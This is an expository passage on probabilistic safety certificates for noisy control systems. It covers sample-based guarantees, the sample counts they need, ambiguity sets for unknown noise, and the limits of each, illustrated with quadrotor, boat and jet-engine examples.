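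One probability is over the sample, which is drawn once, before the designer computes the certificate, and the other is over the disturbances, which are drawn anew in every run. In one example, Wu and colleagues chose r = 0.01 and α = 0.001 and obtained, with 99.9% confidence, a probability of at least 0.95 that the system stays safe for five steps. The combined risk is at most 0.049 + 0.001, or 0.05. But a misleading sample affects every run of every machine that uses the certificate, so averaging over many runs does not reduce that part of the risk.

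A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 terms, so this example needs about 4,400 samples. With the same kind of polynomial, the quadrotor's eta of 0.01 over 600 steps would require about 2.6 million samples, or three days of flight at one sample every 0.1 seconds. The method can also fail to find a region, as it did for a model of a jet engine even with r = 0.99.

The second method requires the condition to hold only on average over the samples, which makes the certificate easier to find. On the jet engine, it came within 0.01 of the result for a known distribution. However, its guarantee covers only one step, and its confidence applies to each state separately. Samples that give a correct bound at one state may give a wrong one at another, and a run passes through many states that aren't known in advance.

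Wu and colleagues consider a fixed system with noise and no second player. A designer could add an adversary to the first method by requiring the condition to hold for every w at each sampled disturbance. The formula for M would stay the same, because it depends on the number of terms in h, not the number of constraints per sample. The result would hold even against an adversary that sees the noise first.

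### Errors inside and outside the set

An ambiguity set covers noise whose shape differs from the assumed distribution, such as noise with heavier tails or a second peak, if the true distribution is in the set. Because the adversary chooses again at every step, the set also covers noise that changes with time or with the state. It covers correlated noise if, at each step, the distribution of the noise given everything that has happened so far is in the set. A gust that blows in one direction for twenty steps is not covered if the set contains only zero-mean distributions.

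If the distribution is unknown but fixed, the game gives the adversary more freedom than it really has, so the guarantee may be too low. Chen and colleagues keep the stronger adversary because the backward recursion does not apply directly when the distribution must be the same at every step. Grand-Clément describes the corresponding difficulty for finite systems, where efficient methods rely on the adversary choosing separately in each state.

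The ambiguity set contains only distributions of the noise w, and the proofs take the dynamics f as given. The set can still cover a small error in f. An error that shifts the boat's next state by at most 0.01 has the same effect as moving the noise by 0.01, so a Wasserstein ball of that radius around the true noise distribution covers it. But a motor that delivers half the commanded thrust shifts the boat by up to 0.5 near the banks, and no useful radius is that large. Similarly, an ambiguity set could account for the noise missing from the quadrotor simulation, but not for a badly wrong model of how the quadrotor responds.

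A designer who doesn't trust f can estimate the whole kernel from observed transitions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) divides the state space into regions and computes upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities, which hold throughout each region with a stated confidence. The adversary can choose any probabilities between the bounds. To extend the bounds from the observed states to the rest of a region, the method needs known limits on how fast the transition probabilities change with the state. It also assumes that the components of the next state are independent given the current state and input.
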